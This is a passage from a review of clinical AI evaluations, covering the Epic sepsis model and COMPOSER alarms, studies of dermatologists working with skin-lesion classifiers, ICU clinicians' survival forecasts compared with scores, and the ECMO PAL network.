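The revised version was better at every site. When Wong and colleagues moved the prediction cutoff back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of its accuracy did not depend on what doctors had already ordered. Its correct alarms were ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

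These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means the model detected about 42% of all cases. The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so each hospital would have to set its own threshold.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether a study scores each patient once or scores every prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the revised Epic model both ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset for sepsis patients and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and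 about six false alarms for each correct one. The alternative checks, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. This gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms for each correct one.

The first method ignores any false alarm that a sepsis patient sets off more than eight hours before onset. Short visits also make the model look better under this method, because half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours and had little time to set off an alarm. In the Berlin intensive-care units, the records of patients without sepsis were longer than the time other patients took to develop it, and the same kind of scoring made the model look worse.

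Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Their hospitals had retrained the model locally, whereas Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version and calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission. The hourly calculation probably lowered their AUC, because higher scores in the first hours, when sepsis is most common, could not raise it.

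Hospitals often mute repeated alarms to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alarms. Even so, the revised model is clearly an improvement. As of August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the first version.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

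An accurate alarm helps patients only if someone acts on it. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied what happened after two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using COMPOSER, a deep network the group had developed. Before giving a warning, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with its training cases and, if they differ too much, returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk estimate. This method, called conformal prediction, had cut false alarms by 75% in earlier work.

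The alarms went to nurses, who each received fewer than two per month. In more than half of cases, the nurse replied that a doctor would be told immediately. The study covered 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. It measured care using the sepsis bundle, a set of timed steps that includes cultures, antibiotics and fluids.

| | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
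|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Complete sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Boussina and colleagues estimate that COMPOSER reduced deaths by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths over five months. They compared the observed death rate with a forecast based on the earlier trend, adjusted for season and for how ill the patients were. The unadjusted difference between the two periods is only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The study had no hospital without the alarm to check that forecast against, because all of the health system's emergency departments used COMPOSER.

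An alarm can also change which patients count as having sepsis. If it prompts more cultures and antibiotics, more people with mild infections will meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the death rate will fall even if the alarm saves no lives. The study's figures imply that sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. Winter may account for the extra patients, since the alarm ran from December to April. Median SOFA and lactate were the same in both periods, which makes a large influx of mild cases less likely.

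The evidence that care improved is stronger than the evidence that deaths fell, because use of the full bundle rose at both hospitals but deaths fell significantly at only one. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to tell a doctor, but nurses probably made that promise for the patients who looked sickest. The launch itself may have made staff more alert to sepsis. That effect could fade, and a simpler alarm might also have produced it.

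### Trials of sepsis alarms

Random assignment would resolve most of these doubts, since season, staffing and new habits would affect both groups alike. Boussina and colleagues describe two small trials. In one, Shimabukuro and colleagues randomly assigned 142 patients to care with or without a machine-learning alarm for severe sepsis, and fewer died in the alarm group. The other tested the Epic score at a single centre, where patients in the alarm group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Boussina and colleagues also cite a much larger study of the TREWS alarm at five hospitals, which found lower mortality when a clinician confirmed the alarm. That study was not randomised, and clinicians may confirm an alarm sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet.

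These results are encouraging, but the trials were too small to show whether alarms save lives. A trial would need about 8,000 sepsis patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%, the effect estimated for COMPOSER. Assigning whole hospitals to use the alarm or not would prevent staff from applying habits learned from it to the comparison group, but would require more patients. De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, reviewed work published through 2025 and still found only limited evidence that such systems improve patient outcomes.

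## From 2020: dermatologists working with a classifier

A melanoma classifier, like a sepsis alarm, helps a patient only if someone acts on its output. The reader studies of 2017 to 2019 compared doctors with networks, so they could not show whether a doctor decides better with a network's help. The Vienna group that had compared 511 readers with 139 algorithms studied that question in 2020. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler explain that they wanted to move the debate from competition towards collaboration.

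### Overlapping errors

Suppose a doctor and a classifier assess the same 100 melanomas and each misses 20. Both have a sensitivity of 80%, but that doesn't determine how many melanomas they would catch together. If they miss the same 20, the classifier can't help the doctor catch any more. If their misses don't overlap, the classifier flags all 20 that the doctor missed, and the doctor could catch all 100, provided they recognise when the classifier is right.

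There is also a risk when the doctor and the classifier make different errors. The classifier now labels as benign 20 melanomas that the doctor had caught, so a doctor who always deferred to it would miss those 20 while catching the 20 they had missed before. The table gives the number of melanomas caught out of 100.

| Melanomas missed by both | Doctor accepts only correct advice | Doctor accepts 60% of correct and 40% of wrong advice | Doctor accepts only wrong advice |
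|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 96 | 83 | 64 |
| 0 | 100 | 84 | 60 |

If the doctor and the classifier make errors independently, they would be expected to share four misses, because the classifier would miss 20% of the 20 melanomas the doctor misses. The doctor could avoid judging the classifier's advice by removing every lesion that either one flags, but that would also combine their false alarms. If each wrongly flags 20 of 100 harmless moles, and they flag different ones, the doctor removes 40.

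Doctors and networks share some errors, since the images that all five of Cino and colleagues' networks misclassified were also hard for experienced dermatologists. Those images were extreme cases, though, so they don't show how many of a single network's errors a doctor would repeat.

### Four forms of advice

For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 readers from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists. Each reader diagnosed batches of 28 dermoscopic images, four from each of seven categories, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help. Three came from the network: its probability for each of the seven diagnoses, a single probability of malignancy, or similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth was the percentage of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis.

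Seeing the seven probabilities raised readers' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and seeing the earlier readers' percentages also helped. The single probability of malignancy did not help. This is unsurprising, because readers had to name the exact type of growth and that number cannot distinguish one harmless type from another. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that it might still help in deciding whether to biopsy. The retrieved pictures didn't improve accuracy either. Readers averaged 16.5 seconds on them, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and enlarged fewer of them as the test went on.

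Less experienced readers tended to gain more, although the correlation was weak (−0.18). Readers with under a year of dermoscopy experience changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years. The classifier's probabilities raised these experts' accuracy by about 13 percentage points when they were unsure, but did not improve it when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that a confident expert should ignore the output or not use it at all.

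The assisted readers' accuracy of 77.0% was about the same as the network's own average of 77.7% on the public test images, with the seven categories weighted equally in both cases. A typical reader could therefore have done about as well by copying the network's top diagnosis every time. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a similar result for PanDerm, the foundation model. Using it raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%, and for melanoma from 69% to 83%, but PanDerm alone scored 81%. Clinicians of low competence gained 17% and highly competent ones 6%. In a clinic, a doctor could also use touch and the patient's history, which neither experiment allowed.

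Combining several people's judgements with the network's did prove more accurate than using the network alone. On 600 images, groups of readers were right 73.7% of the time, the network 76.9%, and the two combined 81.0%, so their errors can't have overlapped completely. A program can combine these judgements without showing anyone the network's output, so no reader has to decide when to trust it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent judgements improves accuracy. Its data include biopsy decisions by some of the 37 dermatologists in an earlier experiment.

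### Following wrong advice

Tschandl and colleagues also gave 155 readers deliberately wrong advice. Where the network's top diagnosis was correct, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. Ordinary advice had raised the readers' accuracy by a median of 9.5 points. The altered advice lowered it by a median of 6.3 points, and experts lost accuracy too.

It isn't clear whether a network's real errors would do more or less harm than the altered advice. The altered advice presented the wrong diagnosis with the network's full confidence, and readers changed their minds more often when the network had high confidence in another diagnosis. Real errors may come with less confidence, but they are also likely to be plausible, whereas a doctor can sometimes dismiss a random diagnosis immediately.

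*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* reports how dermatologists responded to a network's natural errors. Twelve dermatologists classified 1,200 images as melanoma or mole, first alone and then with the network's help. Their sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%, and their specificity hardly changed. In about 10% of cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the network was wrong. The dermatologists switched to the wrong answer in 39% of these cases, with a wide interval of 23% to 56% because there were so few of them.

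*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate how often physicians and a model made errors on the same questions. The experiment used written dermatology questions and a language model that cited its sources, so it is not direct evidence about reading images. Forty-six physicians gave 736 answers, of which 215 were wrong before they had any help. The model was also wrong on 44 of those 215, compared with about 27 if its errors had been unrelated to theirs. If the physicians had kept all their correct answers and followed the model whenever it corrected a wrong one, their accuracy would have been 94%.

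In the study, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They accepted 64% of the advice that would have corrected them and rejected 65% of the advice that would have misled them, close to the middle column of the table above. The study's counts imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better on these questions by accepting all of its answers.

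The citations were meant to help physicians judge the advice, but they may have made wrong answers more convincing. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that a source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they found no support. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random, and a physician already persuaded by an answer may be more likely to judge that its sources support it.

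Doctors may follow wrong advice from colleagues as readily as wrong advice from AI. In the biopsy experiment in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), dermatologists treated advice much the same whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to people. But the human advisers were strangers, and a dermatologist would probably give more weight to a trusted colleague's advice.

### Assistance across skin tones

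Daneshjou's group had closed their networks' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by fine-tuning. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) found that a network with no such gap can still widen the gap in doctors' accuracy. Their participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, who diagnosed photographs of mostly inflammatory-looking conditions, such as eczema and Lyme disease. Melanoma was not among the eight main diseases, so the findings apply to it only by analogy.

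The physicians typed up to three diagnoses and then received one suggestion from the network, which was 47% accurate and did about equally well on all skin tones. With its help, the accuracy of their leading diagnosis rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. Before any help, both groups were a few points less accurate on dark skin. The suggestions widened this gap by about five points among the primary-care physicians but did not widen it significantly among the dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may know too little about how diseases look on dark skin to rule a suggestion in or out.

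In this study, physicians replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the network was wrong. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 39% among the twelve dermatologists, because it also counts cases in which the physician's first diagnosis was already wrong. If a quarter of the first diagnoses were right, 2% of all cases would be 8% of those with a correct first diagnosis, which is still much lower than 39%. The participants had reason to be careful, because they were told in the instructions that the model made mistakes and they learned the correct diagnosis after every image.

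The screen's layout affected the dermatologists' accuracy more than wrong suggestions did. Groh and colleagues randomly varied the order of three buttons, which kept the original diagnoses, added the network's suggestion to them or made it the first choice. Moving the first-choice button from the top to the bottom lowered the assisted dermatologists' accuracy by 12 percentage points, more than the network's suggestions had added on average. A product's design could therefore make it less helpful than its network's accuracy implies.

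### Trials with patients in the room

In most of these experiments, the same person answered first alone and then with advice, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) included a comparison group that could show this effect. At two South Korean hospitals, trainees examined patients with 285 suspicious lesions. One group then consulted ModelDerm, the classifier from Han's team, and the other only reviewed the photographs again.

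The full results are in a doctoral thesis by Kim (2022), *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 58.3% among trainees who used the classifier and from 46.1% to 51.8% among those who only took a second look. The second rise could be due to chance, but if it is real, a second look alone would account for almost half of the assisted group's gain. The assisted trainees changed 41 of their 144 first diagnoses. Of the new diagnoses, 29 were right and 12 were wrong, and the totals imply that all 12 replaced correct ones.

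*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial at a hospital in Seoul that compared assisted and unassisted diagnosis in different patients. The trial enrolled consecutive adults with a lesion that they or a doctor suspected was cancer, and the analysis included 576 cases. Cases were randomly assigned to be examined with or without the classifier. The examiners were four interns with hardly any dermatology experience and four first-year dermatology residents. In the assisted group, the trainee uploaded photographs and received five possible diagnoses and a malignancy score. The endpoint was whether the trainee's first diagnosis was exactly right.

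Doctors were right in 53.9% of assisted cases and 43.8% of unassisted ones (*P* = 0.019). Nearly all of the benefit was among the interns, who were right 54.7% of the time with help and 30.7% without. The residents did not gain significantly. In Kim's thesis, which covers the same trial with slightly different accuracy figures, the assisted residents were right in 51.7% of cases and the unassisted ones in 56.6%. The assisted residents had been right in only 50.3% of their cases before they used the classifier, so their lower score doesn't mean that it harmed them.

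Kim also gives the results for detecting cancer, counting a lesion as flagged if any of the trainee's first three diagnoses was malignant.

| | Sensitivity, assisted | Sensitivity, unassisted | Specificity, assisted | Specificity, unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 80.0% | 56.3% | 81.5% | 68.9% |
| Residents | 88.9% | 86.2% | 56.7% | 57.0% |

Only the difference in the interns' specificity was statistically significant. The interns' sensitivities correspond to about 16 of 20 cancers detected with the classifier's help and 9 of 16 without it, too few cancers to be sure of a difference. The trial included only eight melanomas, too few to establish whether the classifier helps doctors find them.

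The trial is still better evidence than the image experiments, because the trainees could question and examine the patients, and the cases included 30 conditions missing from the classifier's training data. But the trainees could not use dermoscopy, and some of the classifier's training images came from the same hospital. The statistical test treated the 576 cases as independent, although only eight people diagnosed them. With the classifier's help, one resident's accuracy fell by 5.3 points and one intern's rose by 41.4, so eight other trainees could have had quite a different average. Wrong advice lowered the trainees' accuracy in this trial too, by 12.2% when the classifier's three leading diagnoses were all wrong.

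*The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review covering work up to 2025, calls this the first randomised trial to show that AI help makes non-expert doctors more accurate at diagnosing skin growths. The trial's result fits the image experiments, since inexperienced doctors gained most in both. The case for assistance is therefore strongest where no specialist is available, although non-specialists are also the least able to recognise a wrong suggestion. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) pooled many of the assistance studies in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*.

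### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on a classifier for years might become worse at diagnosing without it. In *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (2026), 46.9% of the dermatologists surveyed named loss of skill or over-reliance as a concern, and users of AI were about as worried as non-users. The survey did not measure whether their skills had declined. To measure that, researchers would have to test doctors without the tool after months of using it, which none of the experiments above did.

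Tschandl and colleagues also found that people can learn diagnostic clues from a network. Their network was much better than people at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, which are precancerous patches caused by sunlight. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced its output showed that it relied more on the surrounding skin for this diagnosis than for others. The skin around these patches is always sun-damaged, a clue that doctors who concentrate on the lesion may miss. After a lesson on the clue, 189 medical students recognised 47.3% of the patches without the network's help, up from 32.5%. The study did not test whether they remembered the clue later.

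### From diagnosis to biopsy

None of the gains described so far is a change in treatment. Even in the Seoul trial, the attending dermatologists decided whether to biopsy, so a trainee's better diagnosis didn't necessarily change the patient's care.

A survey of dermatologists suggests that classifiers could lead to more biopsies. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites the survey, in which 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if AI classified it as malignant, while 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a lesion they thought malignant if AI classified it as benign. Doctors who behaved this way would perform more biopsies and catch some extra cancers, but few patients would avoid a biopsy because the classifier correctly labeled their lesion benign.

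Tschandl and colleagues tested how a neural network affected doctors' decisions. They asked 11 doctors to reconsider 79 lesions from patients they had once examined in person, without telling them that the cases were their own. The doctors worked from photographs and basic patient details. After seeing the network's probabilities, they switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no increase in missed cancers.

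The choice of cases favoured that result. Every lesion in the set had already been removed, because the researchers needed a pathologist's diagnosis. The experiment could therefore detect operations that the network might have prevented, but not extra operations caused by its false alarms, because it left out the lesions that doctors had judged harmless and left in place.

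## From 2022: bedside clinicians' survival forecasts compared with scores and models

Intensive-care staff estimate each patient's chance of survival with or without a score. A survival model helps them only if it is more accurate than their estimates or adds information to them. Researchers have tested staff forecasts in several hospitals, but mostly against points scores or without any comparison. Only one of the survival comparisons described here involved a neural network, and it used 20 stored cases.

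### Forecasts in general intensive care

In 2013 and 2014, 47 physicians and 128 nurses at three Philadelphia hospitals forecast outcomes for 303 patients who had needed a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure. They made the forecasts about three to six days after each patient's admission. In the results, published in 2017, the AUC for predicting death within six months was 0.76 for physicians and 0.69 for nurses. About 82% of patients died when a physician predicted death, compared with about 24% when a physician predicted survival. The AUC was 0.90 for the 120 forecasts in which physicians felt confident and 0.70 for the rest of the physicians' forecasts.

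Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021) note in *The simple observational critical care studies* that the Philadelphia forecasts also improved prediction models when added to them, so the staff knew something that the models' inputs did not capture. In their own study in Groningen, a student, a nurse and a physician each forecast much sooner, within three hours of admission, whether the patient would leave hospital alive. Among 827 patients, the AUC was 0.61 for students, 0.62 for nurses and 0.68 for physicians, and combining the three forecasts raised it only to 0.70. Studies that wait a day let staff see how the patient responds to treatment, which probably makes the forecast easier.

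The Groningen physicians expected 17% of patients to die in hospital, and 22% of all the patients did. The gap could reflect optimism, or it could result from the yes-or-no format. A doctor who correctly puts each of ten patients at a 40% risk of death will answer "survive" for all ten, and about four of them will die. The format also lowers the AUC, because a patient with a 5% risk and one with a 45% risk get the same answer.

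Staff in Ghent gave probabilities and did much better. In *PREMIUMS*, Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022) asked physicians and nurses for forecasts within 24 hours of admission, for 602 admissions over 12 weeks. They compared these forecasts with three standard scores and with a random forest trained on 15,000 patients at the same hospital. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

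| AUC | Death in intensive care | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.922 | 0.871 |
| APACHE II | 0.864 | 0.768 |
| SAPS II | 0.840 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.812 | 0.768 |
| SOFA | 0.739 | 0.633 |

Only about 51 patients died in intensive care, so the intervals are wide, and those for staff (0.877 to 0.968) and APACHE II (0.813 to 0.915) overlap. Depauw and colleagues reasonably conclude that staff are at least as accurate as the scores and the random forest. The random forest did no better than APACHE II, even though it was trained on data from the hospital's own patients.

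The staff overestimated the risk of death. They put the average risk of death in intensive care at 15.1%, but 8.5% of patients died there, so they expected about 91 deaths instead of 51. For death in hospital, they forecast 19.9%, and the actual rate was 14.1%. The AUC does not reflect this error, but a family given these figures would receive an overly pessimistic forecast. In a comparison with a machine-learning model for kidney injury, physicians ranked patients about as well as the model did but also overestimated the risk, so the model had the higher net benefit overall.

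A further analysis of 162 surgical patients in Ghent, by Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues, found no significant difference in forecast accuracy between nurses and physicians, or between staff with more than 20 years in intensive care and those with less than five.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, collected 4,071 yes-or-no forecasts about 312 patients at a hospital in Shanghai. Physicians were right 90.1% of the time and nurses 64.4%. But only 15.1% of the patients died within 28 days, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time.

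Most of the physicians' success came from easy cases. Huang and colleagues report that physicians were right in 78% of forecasts for the sicker patients, those with an APACHE II score above 14. Subtracting these from the total leaves 1,318 forecasts about less ill patients, of which 98% were right. The nurses' result is harder to interpret because only 15 of the unit's 60 nurses took part, and only three of them had more than ten years' experience. Those three were right 93% of the time, compared with 53% for nurses with under five years' experience. Huang and colleagues recorded APACHE II and SOFA scores for every patient but did not test how well the scores predicted the same deaths.

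### Four clinicians and a neural network

The comparison that involved a neural network is in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026). One branch of the network processes a ten-second electrocardiogram, and another processes 801 values from the patient's record. The network combines the two to estimate probabilities for 33 outcomes. The group developed and tested it on 27,062 patients from MIMIC-IV, and its AUC for death in hospital was 0.856.

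Four clinicians with intensive-care experience then judged 20 of the test cases for four outcomes: death in hospital, kidney dysfunction, use of a ventilator, and use of drugs to raise blood pressure. This gave 16 comparisons with the network's ROC curve. The clinicians did better than the network in two, about as well in five and worse in nine. After seeing the network's probabilities and reconsidering, they did better in six and worse in five.

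Twenty cases are too few to support firm conclusions. About 15% of the cases in the full dataset ended in death, so a random 20 would include about three deaths, and identifying one more of them would raise a clinician's sensitivity by 33 percentage points. In addition, two of the four outcomes are treatment decisions, and López Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' preferences about treatment may differ. Some of the improvement after clinicians saw the network's output may have come from looking at the cases a second time, as with the Korean trainees who diagnosed skin lesions.

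The design resembles that of the dermatologists' reader studies. Each clinician received a file containing the network's inputs and could not examine the patient. The result therefore cannot be compared with the one from Ghent, where staff made forecasts for patients in their care.

A larger comparison is under way in Bern, with a planned enrolment of 690 according to FindATrial's *Assessing organ failure risk predictions in ICU patients*. In *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues report early results, without figures, in which published machine-learning models predicted circulatory and respiratory failure better than clinicians did. Syfrah's copy of the registration includes a comparison of mortality forecasts, but only as an exploratory analysis.

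### Forecasts for patients on ECMO

None of the ECMO comparisons with clinicians involved a neural network. ECMO PAL, a later network trained on the ELSO registry, was compared with other scores but not with clinicians.

Between January 2020 and November 2021, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Prediction of Survival vs Calculated Prediction Scores*, interviewed staff, including the perfusionists who run the ECMO circuit, within 24 hours of the start of ECMO. They asked whether each patient would survive to discharge and compared the answers with the SAVE score for VA patients and the RESP score for VV patients.

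| Correct forecasts | VA ECMO | VV ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 77% | 45% |
| Nurses | 54% | 47% |
| Perfusionists | – | 64% |
| SAVE or RESP | 14% | 45% |

SAVE's 14% accuracy is strangely low, since tossing a coin would be right about half the time. The study's abstract does not explain how SAVE's probabilities were converted into yes-or-no forecasts, nor does it give the number of patients.

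The obvious rule is to forecast survival when its probability is above 50%. If SAVE's probabilities were correct, that rule would be right more than half the time on average. For example, class III patients have a 42% chance of survival, so the rule predicts death and would be right 58% of the time. The cut-off alone therefore cannot explain a figure of 14%.

A 50% cut-off can make a poorly calibrated, overly pessimistic score appear almost always wrong even when it ranks patients fairly well. In Toronto, where far more patients survived than SAVE predicted, this cut-off would have predicted death for everyone in classes III and IV and been right for only 22% of class III and 39% of class IV, yet SAVE's AUC there was 0.77. Martin's 14% may have arisen in this way, in which case it is weak evidence of whether SAVE could distinguish survivors from those who died.

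Chance probably contributed as well. The difference between physicians and SAVE had a *P* value of 0.021. A gap as wide as 77% to 14% would normally give a much smaller *P* value even with only 20 patients, so the VA comparison probably included fewer than 20.

On VV ECMO, physicians and RESP were both right less than half the time. The perfusionists' lead over RESP was only just significant (*P* = 0.044), and with several professions compared on two kinds of ECMO, one such result could easily be due to chance. Some of the errors may be due to COVID-19, which many VV patients in those months probably had, and which was new to the staff and absent from the data behind RESP. Converting RESP to a yes-or-no forecast also puts it at a disadvantage, because its classes range from 92% survival down to 18%, according to QxMD's *RESP score for VV ECMO survival*, and the middle class, at 57%, only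 slightly favors survival.

The staff also had the same kind of advantage over the scores as the first ECMO neural network, because they could have seen up to a day of the patient's response to treatment.

MedPath's *Estimation of Outcome and Quality of Life in ECMO Patients* describes a pilot study in Düsseldorf that shows the staff's own accuracy more clearly. Between March and November 2023, consultants, residents and nurses completed 135 questionnaires on 50 VA ECMO patients within 24 hours of the start of treatment. Twenty-one of the patients died in hospital. The forecasts had a sensitivity for death of 57.9% and a specificity of 85.9%.

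These percentages come from 57 questionnaires about patients who died, 33 of which predicted death, and 78 about survivors, 11 of which predicted death. Overall, 74% of the forecasts were right, compared with 58% if all had predicted survival. The average of sensitivity and specificity is 0.72, slightly above the pooled AUC for SAVE, but the patients were different, the staff again had up to a day's more information, and MedPath reports no score for the same 50 people. Several staff often judged the same patient, so the 135 questionnaires carry less information than questionnaires about 135 different patients would.

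The forecasts were less useful between days 4 and 7. Sensitivity fell to 35%, and accuracy was 71%, compared with 64% for always predicting survival. The Düsseldorf team suggests that many of the patients with the poorest outlook had already died, leaving cases that were harder to predict.

The same team is following up the pilot with ESTRELLA, an observational study planned to include 1,000 adults on VA or VV ECMO at hospitals across Germany. MedPath's 2025 registry entry lists it as recruiting, with Düsseldorf as the only site so far. The main outcome is how well staff predict patients' everyday functioning after 6 and 12 months, which matters to families and which the SAVE and RESP scores are not designed to predict. The study will also test whether centres that treat more ECMO patients forecast better, and whether staff distressed about a patient's treatment are too pessimistic.

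### What staff know and the tables omit

For *Clinician Perspectives on the Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Decision-Making Process*, Soled, Kruser and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people in nine countries who help decide which patients receive VV ECMO. All of them used age, body mass index and time on a ventilator, which a model can also use, but they treated these numbers as rough signs of something else.

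Clinicians used age as a proxy for frailty, and several contrasted a fit golfer in his seventies with someone of the same age who was often in hospital. Body mass index mattered mainly because fat can block access to the large veins, so a high index counted less against a tall, muscular patient. Some clinicians would refuse ECMO after a week on a ventilator. Others asked how gently the ventilator had been used and whether a new, treatable infection had caused the latest decline. One described a patient who developed pneumonia on the tenth day, went on ECMO and recovered. A table that records only hours on a ventilator cannot distinguish that patient from one whose lungs had been scarring for ten days.

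Cox's students examined patients for cold limbs, mottled skin and slow return of colour after pressing the skin, all of which suggest poor circulation. A developer could add these findings to a model if staff recorded them consistently.

Soled's interviewees also weighed factors that have less to do with whether a patient can survive, such as family support, housing, the years of life the patient might gain and whether the patient had refused dependence on machines. These factors influence who receives ECMO and how long it continues, so they can affect survival even though they reveal nothing about the patient's heart or lungs. They also mean that staff forecasting survival for ECMO patients are judging people whom they or their colleagues have already selected as likely to benefit. That selection removes the clearest cases, which makes the remaining patients harder to rank.

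### When the forecaster also decides

Clinicians' forecasts can be self-fulfilling too, because a physician who expects a patient to die may recommend stopping life support. The article *Prolonging life and delaying death* describes the physician's prediction of a low chance of survival as a powerful predictor of outcome in its own right. Another predictor is the physician's belief that the patient would not want life support, which physicians often assume without asking.

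A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose half of 100 ECMO patients would survive with continued treatment, and a physician picks 20 at random and predicts that they will die. These forecasts are no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. If the team then withdraws ECMO from those 20, all of them die, along with 40 of the other 80. The AUC is now 0.67, about what the Groningen physicians achieved.

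In practice, clinical teams do not act on every forecast of death. In Philadelphia, physicians predicted only 29 of 69 deaths in hospital, and about 20 other patients whom they expected to die were discharged alive. The investigators argued that any self-fulfilling effect was small because the number of predicted deaths was low. These figures limit how large the effect could have been but do not rule it out, because the team changed the aim of treatment to comfort for 73 of the 303 patients, and some of the 29 may have been among them.

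The Groningen study provides an indirect check on whether forecasts contributed to deaths. The students took no part in treatment and were told not to share their forecasts, so those forecasts could not bring about a death. Their AUC was 0.61, almost the same as the nurses', while the physicians, who had the most influence over treatment, reached 0.68. The physicians' higher AUC could reflect that influence, but it could also reflect greater skill, and they gave forecasts for only 507 of the 827 patients.

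Models trained on records of such decisions have the same problem. Staff have a further advantage because they may know that a family meeting about ending treatment is planned for the next day. A forecast based on that knowledge can be accurate, but it isn't a reason to stop treatment because it already assumes that treatment will stop. Cox and colleagues suggest that future studies measure how often teams withdraw care, but the outcomes listed for ESTRELLA do not include this.

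## From 2023: ECMO PAL and the limits of registry data

Ayers and colleagues trained their ECMO network on about 200 patients from one hospital and called for data from several hospitals. The ELSO registry holds records from hundreds of hospitals, and an Australian-led group has used them to train two networks on far more patients. ECMO PAL, published in 2023, predicts survival on VA ECMO, and ECMO PAL VV, published in April 2026, does the same for VV ECMO. Both were tested on thousands of patients, so chance explains little of their results. The main doubts are about which patients reach the registry and how much hospitals record about each one.

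### The VA network

Stephens, Šeman and colleagues (2023), in *ECMO PAL*, started with 22,945 adults who had VA ECMO between January 2017 and December 2020. They excluded patients whose outcome was unknown, those with a long-term heart pump or artificial heart, and those who arrived from another hospital already on ECMO. They counted only each patient's first time on ECMO. The remaining 18,167 patients came from 467 centres. About half had suffered a cardiac arrest in the day before ECMO, and 41.3% left hospital alive.

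The network uses only information from before ECMO starts, including blood gases and blood pressure measured in the six hours beforehand. It can therefore give a forecast as soon as treatment begins, whereas Ayers's network needed two days of blood tests taken after that point.

To find the useful variables among 105 candidates, Stephens and colleagues trained six simpler kinds of model, including logistic regression and a random forest, and measured how much each model's performance depended on each variable. The usual way to measure this is to shuffle one variable's values among the patients and see how much worse the predictions become. Where two variables carried nearly the same information, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, they dropped one if accuracy didn't fall without it. This left 23 variables for a four-layer neural network. They trained it with 20% dropout, which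 switches off a random fifth of the units at each step to keep the network from depending too heavily on a few of them.

In five-fold cross-validation, the network classified 75.5% of patients correctly and had an AUC of 0.83. Stephens and colleagues then tested it on 5,015 adults treated in 2021, of whom 54.4% died in hospital, and compared it with three older scores.

| 2021 patients | AUC | Accuracy |
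|---|---|---|
| ECMO PAL | 0.80 | 72.7% |
| Modified SAVE (SAVE with lactate added) | 0.67 | 62.0% |
| SAVE | 0.61 | 61.1% |
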